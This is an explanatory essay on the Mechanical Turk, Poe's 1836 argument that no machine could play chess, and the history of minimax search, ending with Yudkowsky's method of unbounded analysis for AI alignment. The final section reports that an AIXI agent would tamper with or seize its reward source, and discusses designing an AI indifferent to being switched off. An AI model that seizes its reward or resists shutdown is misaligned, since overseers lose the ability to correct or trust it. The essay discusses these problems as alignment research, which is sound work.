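# Poe's argument against a chess machine and the method of unbounded analysis

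## The Turk and Poe's argument against a chess machine

The Turk was a life-sized figure in Ottoman dress that sat behind a wooden cabinet and played chess against members of the public, on and off, from 1770 until the mid-nineteenth century. Its exhibitors encouraged audiences to believe it was a machine. In April 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* that someone must be hiding inside, but he also mistakenly argued that no machine could play chess without human help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend), later used this mistake to illustrate how people reason about a problem they do not yet understand.

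### The man in the cabinet

Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian nobleman in the service of the Habsburg court, built the Turk in 1769. According to Henry Ridgely Evans, in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton* (1939), Kempelen had told the Empress Maria Theresa during a French performer's show that he could make something far more surprising, and she held him to it. Kempelen died in 1804. His son sold the Turk to Johann Maelzel, a Bavarian musician and showman, who took it to the United States in 1826.

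Maelzel's show followed a fixed routine. The cabinet was three and a half feet long and two and a half high, and it stood on castors, so spectators could see there was no trapdoor beneath it. Maelzel unlocked a small cupboard full of wheels and levers and held a candle at a door behind it, so that light glimmered through. He shut the back door, pulled out a long drawer, and opened a larger compartment that was nearly empty. Then he wheeled the cabinet round to show more clockwork in the figure's back. He locked everything, wound the works with a key, and invited a challenger to sit at a separate table behind a rope. During the game he walked back and forth, copying each side's moves onto the other's board. When people asked him whether the Turk was a "pure machine", Poe's term for a device that runs without human agency, he replied that he would say nothing about it.

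The audience never saw the whole interior at once. The player sat on a seat that slid along greased rails. He stayed in the large compartment while Maelzel lit up the small cupboard, then slid across behind the dummy machinery while Maelzel walked to the front and opened the drawer. The drawer was much shallower than it looked, which left room for his legs. Once the doors were shut, he worked by candlelight and followed the game through magnets inside the challenger's pieces. A small iron disc hung under each of the sixty-four squares of the Turk's board. It rose when one of those pieces landed above it, and dropped and swung when someone lifted the piece away. The player repeated the move on a pegged board of his own. He replied with a pantograph, a jointed linkage that carried the motion of his hand to the Turk's left arm. Evans takes these details from an account that *The Chess Monthly*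 printed in 1857, after a fire had destroyed the Turk, and from corrections by George Allen, a Philadelphia professor who had known Maelzel.

Nobody knows who sat inside the Turk for Kempelen. Maelzel hired strong players, among them Johann Allgaier, who probably beat Napoleon from inside the box in 1809, and Jacques Mouret. In America he relied on William Schlumberger, an Alsatian he had found in a Paris chess café.

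### What Poe found and what he borrowed

Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, where he worked as an editor of the Southern Literary Messenger. The magazine printed his nine-page essay unsigned.

By then the secret had partly come out. In 1821 Robert Willis had shown, in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen*, how a full-grown man could move around inside the box while the exhibitor opened its doors. In 1827 two boys on a Baltimore roof saw Schlumberger climb out of the cabinet on a hot day. The local *Gazette* ran the story, but a Washington newspaper persuaded most people that Maelzel had planted it. In 1834 a Paris magazine published an explanation based on information from Mouret.

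Willis also found strong evidence in how the Turk was wound. In real clockwork a key can turn only so far, and the amount of winding has to depend on how much work the machine does. Willis counted the Turk's moves between windings. It once made sixty-three moves on a single winding, but at other times Maelzel wound it again after seven moves, after three, and once after none. The key appeared to make the same number of turns every time, so it was driving nothing, except perhaps a ratchet to make the sound of winding.

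Poe's seventeen observations vary more in quality. His version of the winding argument relies on what a practised ear would notice. His evidence about Schlumberger is stronger. Schlumberger travelled everywhere with Maelzel and was out of sight during every game, and when he once fell ill in Richmond, the exhibitions stopped. Another observation is harder to explain. Poe reports that a slight motion under the Turk's left shoulder always came about two seconds before the arm moved. If the challenger took back his move in that interval, he says, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had changed nothing on the Turk's board. Poe concluded that whoever ran the figure could see the challenger's table. But a player who followed the game by iron discs could see nothing outside the box. Poe either missed a signal, saw a coincidence, or embellished the story.

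Poe got the mechanism wrong. He thought the man climbed up into the figure's body, looked out through gauze in its chest and reached across with his right hand to work its left arm. This was how Poe explained why the Turk played left-handed. Willis had also put the player's head inside the figure. Poe considered magnets but rejected them because a magnet in a spectator's pocket would interfere with them. He was thinking of magnets as a way to move the arm, and it did not occur to him that the player might use them to track the pieces.

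Not much of the detective work was new, and some readers noticed at the time. In June 1836 the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* complained that other papers had quoted Poe's essay as a brilliant discovery "about a hundred and fifty times", when its whole substance was already in the Edinburgh Encyclopaedia and in David Brewster's *Letters on Natural Magic*, a popular science book of 1832. The notice did credit Poe with some new facts. Poe named Brewster openly and criticised him. He also discussed an anonymous essay from a Baltimore weekly whose title matches Willis's almost word for word, and he supposed the weekly's essay was the original.

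Later scholars have mostly agreed with that critic. Roberta Sharp, in *Poe's Chapters on "Natural Magic"* (1990), credits W. K. Wimsatt with establishing Poe's debt to Brewster in 1939. Wimsatt thought some of Poe's observations acute, but he pointed out that these tend to show that a mind ran the machine, which hardly any well-informed person still doubted, and reveal little about how. John Tresch, in *La puissante magie de la vraisemblance* (1997), calls Poe's technical explanation largely plagiarised, but notes that Poe did not simply copy Brewster's treatment of Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Brewster had closed his chapter on automata with the engine, which he placed far above every other feat of mechanical genius. Poe ranked it below a chess machine, if such a machine were possible.

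### The argument from determinate steps

Babbage, an English mathematician, had designed an engine to calculate and print numerical tables. Poe describes it as a device of wood and metal that could compute astronomical and navigation tables to any length, correct its own possible errors and print the results without help from a human intellect. He writes as if it were running, though Babbage never finished the full engine. The design relied on repeated addition. To tabulate the squares, an operator sets three numbers: the first square, 1; the gap to the next square, 3; and the amount by which the gap grows each time, 2. No one has to make any decisions after that. Adding 3 to 1 gives 4. The gap grows to 5, and 4 plus 5 gives 9. The gap grows to 7, and 9 plus 7 gives 16.

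That is what Poe means by "determinate", his word for a process in which each step follows necessarily from the one before. His argument then goes like this:

1. In a calculation, every step follows from the data and from the steps already taken.
2. That is why we can easily conceive of a mechanism that carries a calculation through to its answer.
3. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the last one. The further a game goes, the less certain the next move becomes, and different onlookers would advise different moves.
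4. Even if the Turk's own movements were determinate, the free choices of its opponent would interrupt and disarrange them.
5. So the Turk's play has nothing in common with the working of Babbage's engine, and a mind must regulate it.

It is unclear how strong a claim Poe is making. He never writes outright that a chess machine is impossible. He writes that if the Turk were a pure machine it would be, beyond all comparison, the most wonderful of human inventions, which seems to leave open the possibility of such a machine. Some of his observations, such as that a true machine would never lose, suppose that someone had built one.

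But Poe also calls the mind's control of the Turk "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration, *a priori*", meaning that one could prove it by reasoning alone, without looking at the machine. Such a proof would have to rule out every mechanism that anyone could put in the cabinet instead. In a footnote in the Southern Literary Messenger, Poe half apologises for piling up observations on a question already "fully decided", and explains that some of his friends find suggestive reasoning more persuasive than strict demonstration. So he probably did think he had shown that the Turk could not be a pure machine, and talked of wonderful inventions to make the idea look silly. But he never gives the demonstration, and goes straight on to how the man was hidden. If the comparison with calculation is supposed to be the proof, it has to show that no mechanism could do what the Turk did.

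Willis had reached the same verdict fifteen years earlier. He wrote that mechanism "cannot be made to vary its operations" to suit the changing circumstances of a game, and that only intellect can do that. Unlike Poe, he distinguished between moving the pieces and choosing the moves. He thought it would be almost insurmountably difficult to build machinery that could carry a hand to any of sixty-four squares, pick up a piece and put it down on any other, but he granted it for the sake of argument and asked where the intelligence to direct it would come from. He took it as obvious that a mechanism could not supply this direction, and did not say why. Poe tried to give a reason. To his credit, this makes his argument much easier to refute than Willis's.

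Evans still gave this reason in 1939, arguing that chess, like cards, deals with the indeterminate and that nobody could possibly construct a machine to play it.

### Where it goes wrong

What Poe says about calculation is true, and it gives a reason to think that a machine can carry out a determinate process. But his conclusion requires that a machine can carry out no other kind, and he does not argue for that. It is a natural thing to believe about brass wheels, since each of their motions follows from the one before. If we grant it, his argument depends on whether playing chess is determinate in the relevant sense.

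Here Poe confuses what the rules permit with what a given player will do. White has twenty legal first moves, so the rules of chess don't determine the first move, but a player's own method can. If a player always begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, that first move is as determinate as the answer to a sum. When spectators recommend different moves, they show that people choose differently, but each might still be following a definite method.

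The data in an algebra problem do not determine the next step either. Given 2*x* + 6 = 10, the laws of algebra let you subtract 6 from both sides, divide both sides by 2, or do any number of pointless things. A method determines which step comes next, and Babbage had built one into his engine. Poe compared algebra with a method to chess without one, and attributed the difference to chess itself.

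A game does not get steadily less certain as it goes on. A player in check sometimes has only one legal move. Maelzel preferred endgames to full games because they were safer. The 1857 account that Evans quotes mentions a little book of seventeen positions, contrived so that the side moving first, which was always the Turk, had a decisive move. Those games began with little of the uncertainty Poe describes.

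The point about the opponent's free will is more persuasive because it is partly right. A chess machine that played through a fixed list of moves, as a music box plays the notes pinned on its barrel, would fail at the first unexpected reply. But a machine does not have to work this way, and a page or two earlier Poe had described one that did not.

The magician of Maillardet was another automaton Poe had found in Brewster. The figure sat by a wall with a wand and a book. A spectator picked one of twenty brass medallions, each engraved with a question, and put it in a drawer. The magician rose, consulted his book and struck the wall with his wand, and a pair of doors opened to reveal a suitable answer. If the spectator shut the drawer empty, the magician looked in his book, shook his head and sat down again. If the spectator put in two medallions at once, the magician answered the lower one.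 Fully wound, the machine ran for about an hour and answered about fifty questions.

As far as Poe tells us, nobody was hidden inside the medallion machine. The choice of medallion was as free as the choice of a chess move, yet it did not disrupt the machinery, which took the choice as new data and proceeded from there in a determinate way. Setting the starting numbers on Babbage's engine is the same kind of free choice. Kempelen's own show included another case, the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a knight must visit every square of the board once. The Turk could complete it from any starting square because the hidden player had a closed loop marked on a pegboard and only needed to join it at the right place. A person did the work, but it required no judgement, and a mechanism could have followed the loop just as well.

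The magician is also evidence against Willis, since it varied its operations to suit what a stranger had just done. It does not show that a machine can play chess, because it had only twenty questions to answer, and a chess player meets far more positions than any craftsman could engrave on brass. A defender of Poe could argue that a machine may hand out answers, but a person has to think of them first. That argument is better than the one Poe printed, and it does not depend on free will or on whether one move follows from another. Answering it requires a rule that gives a good move in any position, including positions nobody has considered.

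## How a machine can choose moves against any opponent

A machine can play a game without knowing how the game will go. It needs only a strategy, which is a rule that gives a move for every position it may face. Whatever move the opponent makes, the machine applies its rule to the new position. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, describes two bad strategies: numbering the legal moves and always playing the first, or picking one at random. He played a few games against the random strategy and usually checkmated it in four or five moves. Even this strategy always gives the machine a move, so the difficulty is in finding a strategy that plays well.

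### Babbage's automaton

Charles Babbage, whose calculating engine Poe had contrasted with the Turk, took up this problem some years after Poe's essay. By then he had designed the Analytical Engine, a far more general machine than the one Poe described, and he wanted to test his methods on an entirely new kind of question. He chose a machine that could play a game of pure skill, such as noughts and crosses, draughts or chess. He describes this work in his 1864 memoir, republished by Standard Ebooks.

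Babbage began by asking people of every age and class whether games of skill required human reason. Nearly all of them said yes, and some argued that otherwise an automaton could play such games. A few who knew some mathematics raised a much better objection than Poe's. They granted that a machine might be capable of playing, but denied that anyone could ever design one, because even simple games involve so many combinations.

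Babbage's argument was short. Suppose the automaton can make the right move from any arrangement of the pieces. Its opponent replies, which produces another arrangement, and by assumption the automaton can make the right move from that one too. So it will win whenever a win is possible from where it started, and the whole problem comes down to finding the best move in a single position. To do this, the automaton asks roughly the following questions in turn:

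1. Is this position possible under the rules?
2. Have I already lost, or already won?
3. Can I win with my next move? If so, make it.
4. Could my opponent win if it were his turn? If so, stop him if possible.
5. Can I make a move that would give me two different ways of winning next time?
6. If none of this settles the matter, what happens three or more moves ahead?

In noughts and crosses, answering the first five questions is usually enough to choose a move, but in chess they rarely help before the last few moves. Nearly all the difficulty in chess is therefore in the sixth question, and Babbage does not explain how the automaton should compare what it finds when it looks ahead.

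Babbage tried to answer the mathematicians. Allowing a hundred moves on each side for the longest game of chess, he found that the combinations available in the Analytical Engine "enormously surpassed" those the game required. He doesn't show the calculation. If he meant that the Engine could represent any chess position, he was right, since fifty wheels with ten digits each can be set in 10^50 different ways, which is more than the number of chess positions. But the Engine would still have to examine a great many positions before it moved, and he doesn't say how long that would take.

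Noughts and crosses needed so few combinations that Babbage easily sketched a mechanism for it. He hoped to pay for the Analytical Engine by exhibiting two mechanical children playing each other, with a lamb and a cock. The winner would clap while the cock crowed, and then the loser would cry and wring its hands while the lamb bleated. Babbage looked into the takings of recent London shows and found that a machine for composing Latin verses had lost money, while the dwarf General Tom Thumb had been the great success. He gave up the plan because it would have taken too much of his time, though according to the Library of America (2018) he still included designs for a noughts-and-crosses machine in his journals late in life.

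### The problem of equal moves

A difficulty new to Babbage was that the machine had no way to choose between two equally good moves and would try to make both at once. He proposed having the automaton count the games it had won, then play move A if the count was even and move B if it was odd. With three equally good moves, it would divide the count by three and choose by the remainder. He remarked that a spectator might watch for a long time before discovering the principle.

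*The Metaphysics of an Automaton*, published in The Spectator in July 1864, placed the limit of mechanism at choices that reasons do not settle. The article conceded that when reasons determine the answer, a machine will follow them more reliably than a person does. When they don't, a person simply picks, but the automaton still needs a rule, even though there is no reason to have one. The article compared such a rule to the etiquette that prescribes tail-coats in the evening. It argued that an automaton could not even perform the simplest free act, tossing up between two equally good courses, and that such acts involved freedom and consciousness.

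This fails as an objection to a game-playing machine. The automaton needs the arbitrary rule only to choose between equally good moves, so any rule will do. The magazine called the difficulty "not insuperable". A machine can also choose at random. Shannon proposed that a chess program do this when moves have nearly equal value, since an opponent who had once beaten a fully predictable program could win the same game repeatedly.

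A free choice may be more than a random one, as The Spectator could answer, but that difference would lie in the chooser's mind and has no bearing on which moves a machine can make. The article's own example doesn't support this answer. As a boy, Babbage had settled his doubts about the Bible by resolving to believe it if he found a certain door open. The only difference the magazine saw between this and his automaton was that the boy had picked his own sign.

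### A machine that won an endgame

Leonardo Torres y Quevedo, a Spanish engineer, built a chess machine that worked entirely by rules of this kind. In a 1914 essay on what he called automatics, quoted in *Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852-1936)* (González de Posada and González Redondo, 2005), he wrote that most people believed machines could take over manual work but never work that required mental faculties. He set out to show that one can always build an automaton whose every act depends on its circumstances, according to any rules the builder chooses.

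His chess player put this into practice. The Torres Quevedo Museum's *The Chess Player* dates it to 1912 and its presentation in Paris to 1914. It had a king and a rook, and its human opponent had only a king. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Leonardo Torres y Quevedo*, it sensed the pieces electrically and moved its own with what was in effect a mechanical arm. McShane (2022), in *El Ajedrecista*, reconstructs the rules it seems to have followed, in this order:

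1. If the opposing king enters the three columns at the edge of the board where the rook stands, move the rook to the other side.
2. If the rook is more than one row away from that king, bring it one row closer.
3. If the two kings are more than two rows apart, move the machine's king one row closer.
4. If the kings are exactly two rows apart, count how many columns apart they are. For an odd number, make a waiting move with the rook. For an even number other than zero, move the machine's king one column closer. For zero, advance the rook one row and give check.

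Eventually one of these checks is mate. McShane tried the rules from a position where, according to his computer, mate was possible in eleven moves. He chose the lone king's moves himself, and following the rules, he needed twenty moves to give mate. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the machine's two pieces always started on the same squares, with the rook in a row between the kings.

Three different pieces can stand on a chessboard in nearly 250,000 ways, though not all of them are legal. Torres did not have to work out an answer for each, so he had partly met the objection that a person must think of every answer before a machine can give it. But he already knew how to win this ending, as any competent player does. No known list of rules for chess as a whole is both as short as his and certain to give the best move.

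### Working back from finished games

Minimax is a rule for the whole of chess, and the person who writes it down only needs to know how the pieces move and how a game ends. It works on the game tree, which is all the ways a game can continue from a position, drawn as branching moves down to the finished games. Score each finished game +1 if the machine has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if it has lost. Then give every earlier position *P* a value *V*(*P*), starting from the end and working back:

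- If the game is over at *P*, *V*(*P*) is the score.
- If it is the machine's turn, *V*(*P*) is the highest value among the positions it can move to.
- If it is the opponent's turn, *V*(*P*) is the lowest value among the positions he can move to.

The machine always moves to a position with the highest value it can reach. Suppose it has three moves, and the opponent has two replies to each:

| Machine's move | Values after the opponent's replies | Value of the move |
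|---|---|---|
| A | +1 or −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 or +1 | 0 |
| C | −1 or 0 | −1 |

After A or C, the opponent can force a win. After B, the best he can get is a draw, so the machine plays B. B also leads to a win if the opponent goes wrong, and it carries no risk of losing, so there is no need to gamble on A in the hope that he misses his winning reply. By taking the lowest value for each move, the machine works out the result it can be sure of getting whatever the opponent does, without predicting that he will play well.

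This only works if every branch of the tree ends, but two players who shuffled their rooks back and forth could in theory go on for ever. The fifty-move rule prevents this by allowing a player to claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Pawns never move backwards and captured pieces never return, so the number of captures and pawn moves in a game is limited. Labelle, in *The longest possible chess game*, counts at most 96 pawn moves and 30 captures. Eight of the pawn moves must also be captures, because otherwise the pawns could not get past each other, which leaves 118 moves that can restart the count. If someone always claims the draw, the longest possible game lasts 5,898.5 moves, the half being a move by White alone.

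*Article 9*, the international chess federation (FIDE) law on draws, lets players choose not to claim a draw, but it ends the game automatically after each side makes seventy-five consecutive moves without a capture or pawn move. With this rule, which FIDE added in 2014, the longest possible game lasts 8,848.5 moves. Each position also has a finite number of legal moves, so the whole tree of possible games is finite.

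Sources disagree on whether Torres's machine could always give mate within the fifty-move limit. According to the museum, it could take as many as 63 moves, which would have let an opponent claim a draw. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it won in under fifty against any defence.

### Who proved that it works

Game theorists usually trace the result behind minimax to a 1913 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, give the usual statement that in chess, White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. They extend it to every two-player game with alternating moves, complete information and a finite number of stages.

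Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated Zermelo's original paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*. They found that he was mainly interested in how long a player with a winning position would need to force the win, and he answered that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. He also showed how to define a winning position exactly, without appealing to an imaginary perfect player, and this is the basis of the modern theorem. He did not work back from finished games, and could not have done so in general, because he ignored the rules that stop play and allowed games to go on for ever.

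Zermelo's proof also had a gap. Dénes König pointed out in 1927 that it did not allow for an opponent who changes his play when a position comes up again. László Kalmár closed the gap soon afterwards and stated the three-way result clearly. In 1928 John von Neumann asked how a player should behave to achieve a good result, which the other three had not asked. The first proof by working backwards that Schwalbe and Walker could find is in his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern, which Shannon cites. Zermelo therefore deserves credit for the idea that a chess position has an objective value, but von Neumann and Morgenstern have the better claim to the method of finding it.

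None of this shows which of the three cases holds for the starting position. Shannon thought the record of master games suggested a draw. In their world championship match, Alekhine won six games, Capablanca won three, and they drew twenty-five.

### What perfect play costs

Shannon described a procedure for perfect chess in a few sentences, then calculated that it would take too long to use. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities. Forty moves by each side give about 10^120 lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. That lower bound is true but far too low, since the arithmetic gives about 3 × 10^106 years.

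Even that figure is for games of ordinary length. The full tree also contains games in which the players move pieces aimlessly for thousands of moves. Labelle puts the number of possible games between 10^29,241 and 10^34,082. The lower figure comes from a computer simulation and the upper one from a calculation.

Shannon's other method was a dictionary that listed every position with the correct move. This would save a great deal of work, because many different games pass through the same position. He estimated that there are about 10^43 positions, but his formula was rough. *Number of Unique Legal Positions in chess endgames* points out that it counts some illegal positions, such as those with pawns on the first row, and leaves out the legal ones that arise after captures and promotions.

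*The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) gives a much better estimate. Tromp and his collaborators constructed a set of 8.7 × 10^45 positions that includes every legal one, drew two million from it at random, and checked whether each could arise in a real game. About 5.5 per cent could, which gives 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, with a margin of error below one per cent. Just writing down the dictionary, at one entry per microsecond, would take about 10^31 years.

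### Would a perfect machine always win?

In the third of his seventeen observations on the Turk, published in the Southern Literary Messenger, Poe noted that it sometimes lost and claimed that a pure machine "would always win". He reasoned that once someone had discovered the principle by which a machine could play chess, extending it would enable the machine to win a game, and extending it further would enable it to win all games. He argued that beating every opponent was no harder than beating one, "as regards the principle of the operations necessary". If the Turk were a pure machine, its inventor must therefore have chosen to leave it unfinished, which Poe thought absurd.

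This claim is partly right, though it is surprising in an essay that also argues from determinate steps that a machine could not play at all. The same minimax rule covers every position and every opponent, and a machine that looks two moves ahead differs from one that looks to the end of the game only in how much it calculates. But that difference is enormous, and Poe ignores it. An inventor might stop short of perfection because he had limited time to build the machine and a perfect one would need 10^106 years to choose a move. His imperfect machine would beat weak players and lose to strong ones, so the Turk's occasional defeats do not show that a person was inside.

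Poe was also wrong that a perfect player must win. In the worked example, the machine chooses correctly but only draws if its opponent replies correctly. And if two perfect machines played each other, they could not both win. Shannon imagined such a game between two players of unlimited intellect. They draw for colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw.

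Shannon also proved that in a version of chess where a player may pass instead of moving, White can always get at least a draw, so no machine could be sure of winning with Black. If White has a winning first move, he plays it. Otherwise he passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position, with no winning move either.

Machines that play perfectly exist for simpler games. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can tell whether a position is won or lost with a short calculation. The player writes the number of matches in each pile in binary, one above the other. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move is losing. Westinghouse exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly at the New York World's Fair. If it had to move first from piles of one, two and three matches, it would still lose to anyone who knew the method.

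Shannon called Poe's inference a clear "non sequitur", because it assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally. This is slightly unfair, since Poe said only that the principle was no harder. But Poe's conclusion doesn't follow from that either, because someone who fully understands the principle may still be unable to build a machine that carries it out.

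## Yudkowsky's lesson about solutions in principle

By 1950 Shannon could say exactly how a machine would play perfect chess, although nobody could build one fast enough. In 1836 Poe could not say what such a machine would have to do. Yudkowsky thinks these are very different kinds of ignorance. When he wrote about them in 2015 and 2016, he thought people trying to align AI systems were in Poe's position.

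Yudkowsky made the case on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which he wrote much of the material on AI alignment. His short page *Mechanical Turk (example)*, which he last edited in April 2016, quotes Poe and states the lesson. It links to a longer page, *Methodology of unbounded analysis*, where he argues the point in full. He also tells the story in *Solomonoff induction*, an Arbital dialogue from December 2015 in which an enthusiast called Blaine tries to persuade a computer scientist called Ashley that programs too slow to run are worth studying.

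The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had already used the example. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wrote that they wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for computer chess. They cited Poe to show that searching a game tree, which seems obvious now, was once not obvious to a clever man. MIRI (2015) repeated the comparison when explaining how it chose its research problems.

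### What counts as an unbounded solution

An unbounded solution is a fully specified program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power, such as minimax on the whole game tree for chess. A bounded solution solves the problem on a computer somebody could build. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Strictly speaking, Deep Blue solved an easier problem, since it played well enough to beat the best human but not perfectly.

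Yudkowsky counts both searching the chess game tree and Solomonoff induction, the subject of the dialogue, as unbounded solutions, but only the search would eventually finish, because the tree is finite. Solomonoff induction, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data, keeps the ones that fit, and gives the most weight to the shortest. It would never finish, because there are infinitely many programs to try. When the dialogue reappeared on the forum LessWrong as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a commenter called gjm complained that this difference makes the comparison with chess misleading.

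Yudkowsky also distinguishes the assumption of unlimited computing power from other unrealistic assumptions, which a bigger computer would not make true. A theorist might assume that an agent knows its environment perfectly or can simulate all of it, that the environment waits while the agent thinks, or that the agent is entirely outside the environment, connected to it only by its senses and movements.

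The assumptions of an unbounded analysis are nearly all harmless in chess. The machine has the rules and the full position, its opponent has to wait for it to move, and no legal move can alter its workings. So Shannon's procedure fell short of a working machine only in the amount of calculation it required. A household robot, by contrast, has to deal with things it can't see and people who don't wait for it, and it can be damaged by a fall down the stairs.

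### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky states his argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one.
2. So anyone who has a bounded solution also has an unbounded one, and anyone who has no unbounded solution has no bounded one either.
3. On an unlimited computer, it doesn't matter how much work a program does. Someone who still can't say what program to run must be missing something other than speed.
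4. What they are missing is an understanding of what work the problem requires.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The last two are more substantial because they imply that a person who lacks a program does not understand the problem.

The converse of step 2 is false, as Yudkowsky points out. Someone can have an unbounded solution and still be decades from a bounded one. Shannon's paper came 47 years before Deep Blue's victory, which required new ideas as well as faster hardware. One important new idea was alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move already examined. Suppose a machine's search has shown that move B guarantees a draw, and then shows that the opponent has a winning reply to move C. The machine can reject C without examining the other replies.

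In the Arbital dialogue, Blaine complains that people overreact to the 47 years and conclude that unbounded solutions are worthless. He says that someone still arguing about whether chess requires a mind is 150 years from a champion machine, whereas Shannon was only about 50 years away.

Soares and Fallenstein add a reason why an unbounded solution might help with the practical work. They think it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic, or rule of thumb, before understanding trees and backtracking. One such heuristic is that it is good to have more pieces than your opponent. Pieces don't count towards the result of a chess game, but a player with more of them usually has a better chance of winning, so counting them is a quick way to guess the value that a full search would find. Without the idea of that value, it is hard to say what the rule is supposed to estimate, or what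 would be an error.

### "Can I write code yet?"

To check whether someone has an unbounded solution or only thinks they do, Yudkowsky suggests the question "Can I write code yet?" He imagines a philosopher who holds that an ideal chess program should evaluate the ideal goodness of each move. The philosopher gives this goodness a symbol, which makes the paper look very formal, but never says what determines a move's goodness.

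Suppose a programmer tries to turn the theory into a program. She writes the code that accepts the opponent's moves and displays the board, and uses random numbers for the goodness of each move until she can write the module that calculates it. When she gets to that module, which needs minimax, she has no idea what to put in it. Her program can already play legal chess, about as badly as Shannon's random strategy, but the theory she started from has contributed nothing.

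The programmer discovered the gap when she couldn't finish the program, so she didn't have to run it and watch it lose. Yudkowsky concludes that she could have discovered it sooner, because the code for displaying a chessboard had nothing to do with her confusion and writing it only delayed her. With practice, she might have noticed the same gap by trying and failing to outline the program on a whiteboard.

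Babbage's list of questions for his automaton passes this test for noughts and crosses but fails it for chess at the sixth question, which is about looking further ahead.

Yudkowsky suggests that trying to build something might have helped Poe. Poe might have conceded that gears could check whether a proposed move was legal. If he had designed those gears, and then tried adding more to pick out particular legal moves, he might have begun to suspect that a machine could play chess, and perhaps even thought of search. This is a guess, but Babbage's case makes it more plausible, since he started by writing down a procedure and got as far as looking ahead. Yudkowsky doesn't think Poe would have needed to build the gears. Thinking about the structure of the game on paper might have been faster.

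Yudkowsky thinks the most obvious reason Shannon found the answer more easily than Poe is the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who in the 1930s made precise what a mechanical procedure can compute. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Babbage already had a general-purpose computer in mind in 1864 and still did not come up with minimax. He lacked the idea of working back from finished games, which Shannon could find in von Neumann and Morgenstern.

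### From chess to AI alignment

Yudkowsky applied the test to alignment by asking for a program that would be a "nice" AI if run on an impossibly large computer. He thought nobody could write one. If he was right, nobody had a bounded solution either, and researchers were still confused about what the program would have to calculate.

MIRI chose a goal that is much easier to define than "nice", so that nobody could blame all the trouble on the word's vagueness. Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories. You want the universe to contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and you don't care what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. What program should you run?

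The closest thing to an answer was AIXI, an agent design that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about its environment, discards those that contradict its observations, and weights the rest by simplicity. Then it chooses the actions that these hypotheses predict will bring the most reward. AIXI would do extremely well at any task in which something outside the agent keeps score, provided the agent can't tamper with the scoring.

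MIRI imagines that the score comes from an indestructible box. If the box could be broken, the plan with the highest predicted score would very likely be to open it and make it show the maximum score forever.

Even an indestructible box would not make AIXI a diamond-maker. AIXI uses its hypotheses only to predict what it will observe, including its reward, if it acts in a certain way, and never looks inside them. An agent that cares about diamond itself has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count their bonds. But each hypothesis is an arbitrary program, and nobody had said how to tell which part of it represents carbon. The agent may also learn new physics and replace the atoms in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons, and it would then have to recognise diamond among those particles.

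A chess program doesn't have this difficulty, because the rules define which finished positions are wins, and the program can check. For the diamond-maker, the amount of diamond in a possible future is like the goodness of a move in the philosopher's paper, in that everybody roughly knows what it means but there is no code for it.

Yudkowsky values AIXI partly because its faults are clear. Hutter specified it completely, so critics could show that it would try to seize control of its own reward, and its defenders could not reply that they had meant something else. Yudkowsky thinks this precision makes it easier for researchers to agree on what follows from an idea.

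Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, quotes an email in which Yudkowsky uses the example of an off switch to describe the order in which he expected progress. At first people joke that it might be dangerous to be the person holding the switch. Then they recognise the open problem of designing an AI that is indifferent to whether anyone switches it off. Next they solve the problem in unbounded form, and much later they make the solution work with the machine learning methods then in use. Yudkowsky counts the first proposal for such a design, by Stuart Armstrong, as real progress even though it "completely failed to work", because it moved people beyond joking.

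Soares and Fallenstein accept that in many fields people have built working things before they had a theory of them, but argue that alignment is different because mistakes could kill people. A programmer who doesn't understand why a chess heuristic works may lose some games and can then try another. Soares and Fallenstein don't think trial and error would be safe with a machine much smarter than its makers.

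### Two ways to get an unbounded solution wrong

Yudkowsky admits that unbounded analysis has dangers. Nobody can run the programs, so mistakes that an experiment would expose can go unnoticed. He also describes two ways a theorist can produce something that looks like a solution without becoming any less confused.

An unbounded analysis can assume away the confusing part of a problem. Suppose an AI is about to build a more capable successor and wants to make sure it will keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the AI could simulate the successor exactly and approve the design if the results were good, but only if the AI were larger than the successor. It could therefore approve only successors weaker than itself, and the problem was about building a stronger one. As Soares and Fallenstein put it, if an agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor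 would not be any smarter.

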